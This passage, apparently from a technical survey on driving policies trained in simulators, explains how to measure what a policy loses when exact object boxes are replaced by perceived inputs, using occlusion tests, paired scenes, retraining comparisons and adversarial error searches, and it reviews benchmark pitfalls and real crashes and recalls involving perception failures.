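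These figures probably understate the effect of a fault when it occurs. In half of the fault settings, the software decided once, at the start of a run, whether the fault would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. The average probability was 18%, so about four in ten of the runs counted as faulty contained no added fault. The car followed a simple rule for choosing gaps in traffic, and a learned policy might be sensitive to other errors.

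Ma and colleagues inserted pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded Waymo traffic and ran each planner twice, once with hidden road users removed from its input and once with them included. The hardest tests were those in which a search through 1,316 manoeuvres found a safe one only if the road user was visible earlier. In these tests, PDM-Closed hit the pedestrian 83.8% of the time when it received only visible road users and 53.5% of the time when it also received hidden ones. A benchmark that supplies bounding boxes for all road users, including hidden ones, would produce a collision rate near the lower figure.

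A cautious planner depends less on information about hidden road users. A slower version of IDM hit 11.6% of the pedestrians when hidden road users were removed from its input and 3.1% when they were included. But it also drove slowly when there was no hazard, covering only 24 metres in four seconds, compared with 41 for PDM-Closed.

Many simulators have scenes in which a pedestrian starts moving when the car reaches a certain point. Changing the agent's input can alter the car's speed and therefore the pedestrian's timing, which can distort the comparison. Ma and colleagues repeated the affected tests with fixed start times. In 140 cyclist tests, this lowered PDM-Closed's collision rate by 15 percentage points, but the planner still collided 7.9 points more often when its input included only visible road users.

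A collision that disappears when the planner is told about a hidden road user does not show that the planner needed the extra information. PDM-Closed had 56 such collisions in one set of tests. In 35 of them, a safe manoeuvre was still available after the road user came into view, so the planner could have avoided the collision by reacting better to what was visible.

A test that shows no change can also mislead. LatentDriver's collision rate was the same with and without hidden road users. Ma and colleagues suspect this is because its input covers only an 80-by-20-metre area, so a road user could be visible and still be missing from the input. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test that corrupted only the traffic lights and signs its planner received, with wrong distances, missed detections and false ones. The planner's performance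 declined gradually. This is a good sign if the planner uses the lights, but a planner that ignores them would show no decline at all. A developer should therefore include an extreme setting, such as turning every light from green to red, to confirm that the signal has any effect.

Changing individual objects in a simulated scene can reveal unexpected dependencies. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) altered the ground-truth object boxes that their CARLA planner receives. When they removed the traffic cones behind a construction sign, the planner drove on as if the sign were not there. When they moved the whole obstacle to the opposite lane, the planner swerved anyway. Its training data had always contained the same arrangement. The experiment shows that the planner depended on the cones, but this dependence came from a gap in the training data, which better perception would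 not fix.

### Comparing scenes that differ only in a hidden road user

Suppose two scenes with a van are identical except that a pedestrian stands behind the van in one of them. Until the pedestrian comes into view, the car's sensors would record the same thing in both. If the policy drives more slowly before then in the scene with the pedestrian, it is using information that the sensors could not supply.

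The pedestrian has to be completely out of sight. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) describes a suitable check, which traces lines of sight from the car and treats the outlines of visible road users as obstacles. It accepts a position only if the hidden road user's whole outline is out of view and doesn't overlap anyone else's. For a camera policy, the developer can also compare the two sets of rendered images pixel by pixel, which would reveal the pedestrian's shadow or reflection.

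The measure is the difference in speed at the last moment before any part of the pedestrian becomes visible:

D = speed without the pedestrian − speed with the pedestrian

If the policy and simulator contain no randomness, the speed difference D should be exactly zero, and even one pair with a nonzero D is evidence of a leak. Otherwise the developer needs many pairs, plus a control that runs the same scene twice. If D has a standard deviation of 1 km/h across pairs, its average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.1 km/h, so an average of 0.2 km/h would begin to be distinguishable from noise.

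There are harmless reasons for a difference:

- The policy may remember the pedestrian. Papais (2026), in *BeyondSight*, presents a camera-based system that keeps track of a road user who has disappeared behind a vehicle and leaves more room. The pedestrian must therefore stay hidden for as long as the policy's memory lasts.
- Another driver with a clear view may brake for the pedestrian, and the policy may react to that car. Replaying the other traffic identically in both scenes prevents this.
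- A pedestrian whom the detector missed may still be partly visible. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that UniAD's internal features contained information about objects its detector had not reported.

Pairing also prevents a false alarm that can arise from a single scene. The planner studied by Gerstenecker and colleagues had learned to recognise an arrangement of parked cars that CARLA uses only in the scenario where one of them pulls out. It therefore sometimes slowed down before the car had begun to move, which could be mistaken for access to future information. With the same arrangement and a car that stays parked, the planner would probably slow down too, and D would be close to zero.

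If the difference remains after these checks, the leak is in the input. In a policy that receives boxes, the most likely source is the hidden pedestrian's box. In a camera policy, it is more likely to be a goal taken from a recording in which the human driver had to stop.

A camera policy can pass this test and still be dangerous. If it drives past every van at full speed, its D is zero in every pair. To detect this behavior, the developer has to let the scenes continue and count the collisions after the pedestrian steps out.

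### Retraining on perceived inputs

The remaining question is how much of the loss better training could recover. The developer trains a second policy with the same network, reward and amount of practice, but gives it perceived inputs. The reward still uses the true state. If C(a, b) is the collision rate of a policy trained on input a and tested on input b, the total loss splits into two parts:

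C(exact, perceived) − C(exact, exact) = training loss + perception loss

training loss = C(exact, perceived) − C(perceived, perceived)

perception loss = C(perceived, perceived) − C(exact, exact)

In the earlier example of a detector that misses one pedestrian in five, the same calculation with costs instead of collision rates gave a training loss of 1.098 and a perception loss of 0.9. The best possible policy was known in that example, but in practice the second policy may have learned less well, so some of the "perception loss" may be a training problem. Learning curves help to check this. After about 500 episodes, the agent that Grabowsky and colleagues trained with correct perception often finished its drives, but an agent whose input sometimes lacks the car ahead may need far more episodes.

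If the developer continues training the old policy instead of starting again, the comparison needs a control that gets the same amount of further training on the old inputs. Ma and colleagues used such a control with LatentDriver, although they changed the training examples rather than the perception. Further training on a mixture of recorded drives and demonstrations of safe reactions to inserted road users cut its collision rate from 73% to 24% in 484 tests that had a safe way out. After further training on recorded drives alone, the rate was 78%, so the improvement came from the demonstrations.

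Slower driving explained much of that difference. With no hazard present, the version trained on demonstrations covered 58 metres in eight seconds, compared with 71 for the control. When the researchers slowed the control so that it covered the same distance, this alone produced 57% of the reduction in collisions. A developer who retrains on perceived inputs should make the same comparison, because a policy can reduce collisions by driving slowly everywhere.

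### Reading a set of results

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a policy trained on exact boxes and then run through all four tests in 1,000 scenes, some with road users hidden behind parked vans.

| Test | Condition | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|---|
| Input swap | exact inputs | 10 collisions |
| Input swap | perceived inputs | 48 collisions |
| One signal | estimated velocities | 14 collisions |
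| One signal | hidden road users removed | 31 collisions |
| One signal | perceived traffic lights | 11 collisions |
| One signal | detected lanes | 12 collisions |
| Paired scenes | speed just before a pedestrian appears | 38 km/h with pedestrian, 46 km/h without |
| Retraining | more training on exact inputs, tested on perceived | 46 collisions |
| Retraining | more training on perceived inputs, tested on perceived | 22 collisions |

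Perceived inputs add 38 collisions. Removing hidden road users alone adds 21, and the paired scenes confirm that the policy had been slowing for people no sensor could detect. The results for traffic lights and lanes are too close to 10 to mean much. The single-signal increases add up to 28, so the other 10 collisions must come from errors not tested separately, such as false detections, or from combinations of errors.

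More training on exact inputs removes only 2 collisions, while more training on perceived inputs removes 26. That still leaves 12 more collisions than with exact inputs, and better perception could be expected to remove at most those 12. This developer should train with occlusion before paying for a better detector, and should check that the retrained policy isn't avoiding collisions just by driving more slowly. If retraining had left 45 collisions and the learning curve had levelled off, the detector would be the first thing to suspect.

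### Searching for the errors that cause a crash

All four tests use typical errors, so they can miss a rare combination that leads to a crash. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, developed a way to search for such combinations. They looked for the best-looking perception output that still made the car crash:

maximise the detection score, subject to a collision

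The search first deletes one road user from the planner's input for the whole drive. If this causes a collision, it shortens the period when the road user is missing, by repeated halving, to roughly the shortest gap that still causes one. It then puts detections back at random, with small errors in position and angle, and keeps each change that raises the score without preventing the crash.

In five CARLA scenarios, the team tested one planner that optimises its path and another that follows its lane using IDM. Both had been tuned until 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each scenario caused no collision. The search still found collisions in all five scenarios. The score is the nuScenes detection score, which combines precision with errors in the boxes and has a maximum of 1.

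| Planner and scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, following a car | 148 | 327 | 0.81 |
| IDM, following a car that overtakes | 67 | 615 | 0.94 |
| Optimising planner, overtaking | 22 | 706 | 0.96 |
| Optimising planner, right turn | 27 | 600 | 0.97 |
| Optimising planner, left turn | 1 | 389 | 0.98 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause a crash. Most of the outputs that caused crashes scored higher than 99% of the real detector's outputs on recorded drives. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence of safe driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also criticizes standard scores for treating all errors equally, and proposes measuring how hard the car would have to brake because of a missed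 object.

The search shows that such errors exist, but not how often they occur. Zero collisions in 100 random samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. However, small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash, so each dangerous combination covers only a small range of possible outputs. Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of these combinations.

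*EMPERROR* searched on real recordings, with a more realistic source of errors. Its generator learned to imitate three camera-based detectors, including their false detections, and describes each error pattern with a set of random variables z. The search adjusts these variables to bring the planned path as close as possible to another road user, while keeping each one within a set distance of its mean:

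|z − mean| ≤ κ × standard deviation

The planner was a small neural network that had learned from human driving, and a separate version was trained on each detector's output. Its planned path led to a collision in 3.2–3.4% of scenes when it received the detectors' real output, and in 3.4–3.6% when it received the generator's typical errors. The search raised the collision rate to 4.3–4.8% with κ = 1 and to 5.9–6.3% with κ = 3. The largest increase, from 3.36% to 6.20%, was reported as 85%.

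These planners had already been exposed to detector errors, so unfamiliar input cannot be the whole explanation. But each test evaluated a single three-second plan, and a car that replans several times a second might correct the mistake. The paper also reports no results with exact boxes, so its figures measure sensitivity to unusual errors rather than the performance lost without access to the true state.

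### Two traps in benchmark tables

Planners with exact inputs often appear in the same table as camera-based ones, though Gerstenecker and colleagues clearly distinguish the two. On Bench2Drive, their planner scored 92.4 with exact boxes, and the best sensor-based system in the table scored 86.8. On CARLA's long validation routes, the distance-adjusted scores were 28.6 and 4.9. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) also found that privileged inputs help most on long routes.

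An agent labeled "camera-based" may still depend on signals it won't have when deployed. In Look's table of published HUGSIM results, TerraTransfer++ has the highest average, 54.7, but according to a footnote, it uses the end point of the recorded route as its goal. UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 depending on the simulator version. Benchmarks for motion prediction, which is forecasting where other road users will go, have a similar problem. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), they often supply inputs without the errors of real perception software.

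The score can also mislead. A score computed from the true state shows whether the car avoided a pedestrian, but not whether the car could have detected the pedestrian in time, so it can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose a benchmark has 100 scenes with a parked van, and a pedestrian steps out in 5 of them. Slowing down prevents a collision but reduces progress by 20%, which lowers the nuPlan score for that scene from 100 to 93.75. A collision lowers it to 0.

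| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Has exact boxes, slows down only when a pedestrian is there | 99.7 |
| Has visible boxes only, never slows down | 95.0 |
| Has visible boxes only, slows down for every van | 93.75 |

Only the last policy, the careful one, would avoid all five pedestrians on a real road. If the benchmark removed hidden pedestrians from the input, the first policy would no longer slow down in time and its score would drop to 95.0. The careful policy would still come last, because the score penalizes five collisions less than a small delay in every scene.

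## Checking the agent on real roads

A simulator can count every collision and measure how close the car came to every pedestrian, because it stores everyone's position. No such record exists on a real road, so the developer has to estimate the reward and the score from other sources, each of which misses some dangerous moments.

### Substitutes for the true state

| Substitute | What it can show | What it misses |
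|---|---|---|
| Perceived state, recorded during the drive | distance and time to collision for every reported object | anything the software never reported; errors in reported positions |
| Auto-labels | objects the car reported late or only briefly | objects that no sensor picked up |
| Human review | ignored signs and gestures, poor judgement | recordings nobody watches |
| Contact | collisions | every near miss |
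| Driver takeover | situations the driver considered dangerous | hazards the driver overlooked or noticed too late |

The hardest case is a near miss with an object that the perception system never detected. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the car passes 40 centimetres away at full speed. A score computed from the perceived state would be perfect because that state doesn't include the pedestrian. There was no collision, and the safety driver may have been watching the other side of the street. Reviewers who watch only recordings with hard braking or a takeover would miss this one.

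Auto-labels offer the best chance of finding a near miss with a pedestrian obscured by a van. Once the car has passed the van, a rear camera may show the pedestrian in full view, and labelling software can use those later frames to work out where the pedestrian was during the near miss.

The earlier detector that misses one pedestrian in five shows how good the auto-labels have to be. Let the penalty of 100 now apply to passing dangerously close to a pedestrian, which leaves no contact to record. If the auto-labels contain a share c of the pedestrians the detector missed, the policy that slows down only for reported pedestrians has a measured cost of

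cost = 0.098 + 2c

Always slowing down has a penalty of 1, so the safer policy ranks first under the auto-labels only if they recover more than 45% of the missed pedestrians. The developer cannot measure this share, c, from the car's recordings alone, because a pedestrian missing from both the detections and the auto-labels would not be counted. Measuring it requires either a second viewpoint, such as a camera at a junction, or a closed track where a dummy steps out at a known place and time.

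Takeovers need sorting before they can serve as a training signal. *DRARL* (2025) improves a driving policy using robotaxi takeovers, which are scarce, often with only one example of a kind, and sometimes unrelated to the policy. A model estimates whether the situation was unlike those the policy was trained on. If it wasn't, the method treats the takeover as casual and does not change the policy. If it was, the policy trains in an imagined environment built around the reason for the takeover. This filter could discard the most important cases if it examines only the perceived state, because a takeover for an undetected pedestrian would then look like an unnecessary one on an empty road.

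Human reviewers can also notice an event without recognising its importance. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Field monitoring detected the event, but it was only later recognised as the first known case of the fault that led to a recall, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

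### A small robot with large perception errors

In *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Li and Okhrin (2023) trained a policy on a circular track in a simulator and then ran it on Duckiebots, small robots that drive on model roads. This older experiment shows how well a policy can cope with poor perception and how hard it is to score the result.

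The policy's input was a few numbers, including the robot's speed, its distance from the lane centre, its angle to the lane and the time to collision with a vehicle ahead. On the robot, separate perception software estimated the distance and angle by finding the coloured lane markings in the camera image. Two other inputs compared the robot's position and heading with an ideal path. These were available only in training, and in tests the software's estimates of distance and angle replaced them.

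Li and Okhrin measured the perception error in a second simulator, because they had no true values to compare against on the real track. The typical error was 4.6 to 6.7 centimetres, depending on the track, in a lane 23 centimetres wide. In a 3.5-metre traffic lane, an error of the same proportion would be 0.7 to 1 metre.

The policy still drove well on a real circular track, where its average speed was up to 65% higher than that of a conventional controller using the same perception software. Across three robots, it left the road and needed human help only once. On an older robot, images arrived about 0.2 seconds late, and the robot moved roughly 8 centimetres in that time. The policy struggled in sharp turns on this robot but returned to the lane.

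Two other learned agents did about as well in simulation but failed on the real track. One steered directly from images. The other also had a separate perception module, a neural network that estimated the robot's offsets from the lane. That network had trained on few images from near the edge of the left lane, and its estimates became unpredictable there. Separating perception from driving therefore does not guarantee that a policy trained in simulation will work on a real track.

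In the real-world tests, the same perception software guided the robot and measured its distance from the lane centre, a weakness that would matter more on a street. If that software places the lane centre 5 centimetres too far left, the robot drives 5 centimetres too far left and its measured deviation is zero. Li and Okhrin acknowledge that these values give only a rough impression. They also filmed the drives and counted human interventions, two checks that don't depend on the robot's own estimates. The experiment included slower and parked vehicles but no pedestrians, so it provides no evidence about people who step out from hidden positions.

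### What DriveRL's road test supports

In September 2026, Xiaomi EV reported that it had deployed DriveRL on a small fleet of cars. This deployment is much closer to ordinary traffic. For the road version, the team took starting scenes and goals from Xiaomi's own driving logs but did not train the agent to imitate the driving in them. The team used auto-labels as the true state, mixed in recorded perception output, and varied the simulated conditions widely.

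The team also turned on self-play, so that copies of the policy drove some of the other vehicles. *DriveZero* reports that this helped only slightly on nuPlan and attributes the small gain to the benchmark's rule-based traffic. The team used self-play for real roads because real drivers respond to the car in ways that recorded or rule-based traffic does not.

Using the car's own detection, mapping and navigation software, DriveRL drove on a crowded urban road in dense traffic, and Xiaomi published a video.

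The demonstration supports the claim that a policy trained on boxes in a vectorised simulator can control a real car using detected boxes and lanes, even in difficult traffic. *DriveZero* gives no distance, number of takeovers or failure rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the policy needs help. It also doesn't show which part of the training mattered, because Xiaomi doesn't report a road test of the same policy trained without recorded perception errors. DriveRL drove the car, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the camera-only student would drive.

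Reporting the distance driven would have helped even if nothing had gone wrong. After n kilometres without a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per kilometre, at 95% confidence. A 100-kilometre drive without a takeover would therefore be compatible with a true rate of one every 33 kilometres. Sisask and colleagues cite Gigaflow's result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, in traffic made up of its own copies. To show the same rate on roads, a fleet would have to drive about 9 million kilometres without an incident.

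Few other developers who train in vectorised simulators have reported road results. Wu and colleagues, at the simulation company Applied Intuition, validated TerraZero on three public datasets. Sisask and colleagues intend their policy for a particular car and city but consider its collision and off-road rates too high for real streets. In constructed scenes on the Tartu map, the policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of cases.

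Their work also shows that transfer can fail for reasons other than perception. Until the team varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration commands, its policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. A developer whose policy weaves on the road should therefore check how the car responds to commands before looking for a fault in the lane detector.

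### A pedestrian with changing labels

Crash investigations provide some of the most detailed public records of perception errors. The crashes and recalls described below show which kinds of error a driving policy may have to handle, though none is known to be linked to rewards computed in a simulator.

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors worked, and the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

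| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
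| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it had no record of her movement across the road. When the class briefly stayed the same, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

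A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have given the software enough time to stop the car. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by 5 metres per second squared each second, so a full stop from 44.6 mph would have taken about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres were left.

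By design, the software then held back braking for one second to avoid unnecessary emergency manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact, so a log of takeovers would have contained no warning about this pedestrian until the crash. A time-to-collision reward computed from the predicted paths would have shown no danger until about 1.5 seconds before impact. If she had crossed slightly earlier and escaped, how close she came might not have appeared in either record.

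Error models that cover only missed detections and wrong positions would not reproduce this failure, because they would count the woman as detected for more than five seconds, although the predictions about her were wrong for most of that time. A developer whose perception software assigns classes should also simulate class changes and lost tracking history, and check how each affects the estimated speed.

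The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone, rather than these errors. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes.

### A collision the car misclassified

The October 2023 crash of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco shows that even contact can be an unreliable signal. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the impact.

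The perception errors came afterwards. The woman dropped out of the lidar detector's view, and the software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car therefore tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. The software also had the car's location wrong and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked her, Fox Business reports. As in Tempe, the investigators found no sensor fault.

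A simulator reports each collision along with the identity and position of whatever the car hit. A real car has to infer this from its motion and whatever its sensors can still detect. Many simulators also let developers end training runs at the first collision, and a policy trained only this way gets no practice in what to do next. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Cruise heavily redacted Exponent's analysis before releasing it, so the public account has gaps.

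### Recalls in 2026

Recent recalls involve errors that are harder to express as a missing or misplaced box. Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in July 2026 after some drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix where cars passed ramp-closure signs without recognising them, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area where cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The filing lists as causes both a failure to recognise the construction zone and too much priority for avoiding other hazards, so perception was only part of the problem. One fix makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is the kind of caution a policy needs when its perceived state is uncertain.

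A second Waymo recall, in November 2026, followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. The car had obeyed an officer, but its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the officer had waved the car to a stop, but after passing traffic hid the officer, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. To handle this, a policy has to remember the instruction while the officer is out of view, so training with hidden road users would not be enough if the policy's memory lasted only a second.

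The clearest recent case of a wrong perceived state led Zoox to recall 105 robotaxis. In June 2026, heavy smoke hid a fire scene that had no cones around it. An empty Zoox car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. A simulator that stores only boxes, lanes and signals has no smoke in its true state, so adding errors to that state would never produce this scene. A developer would first have to add smoke to the simulator as an area that blocks the sensors, and then penalise the policy for driving into it at speed.
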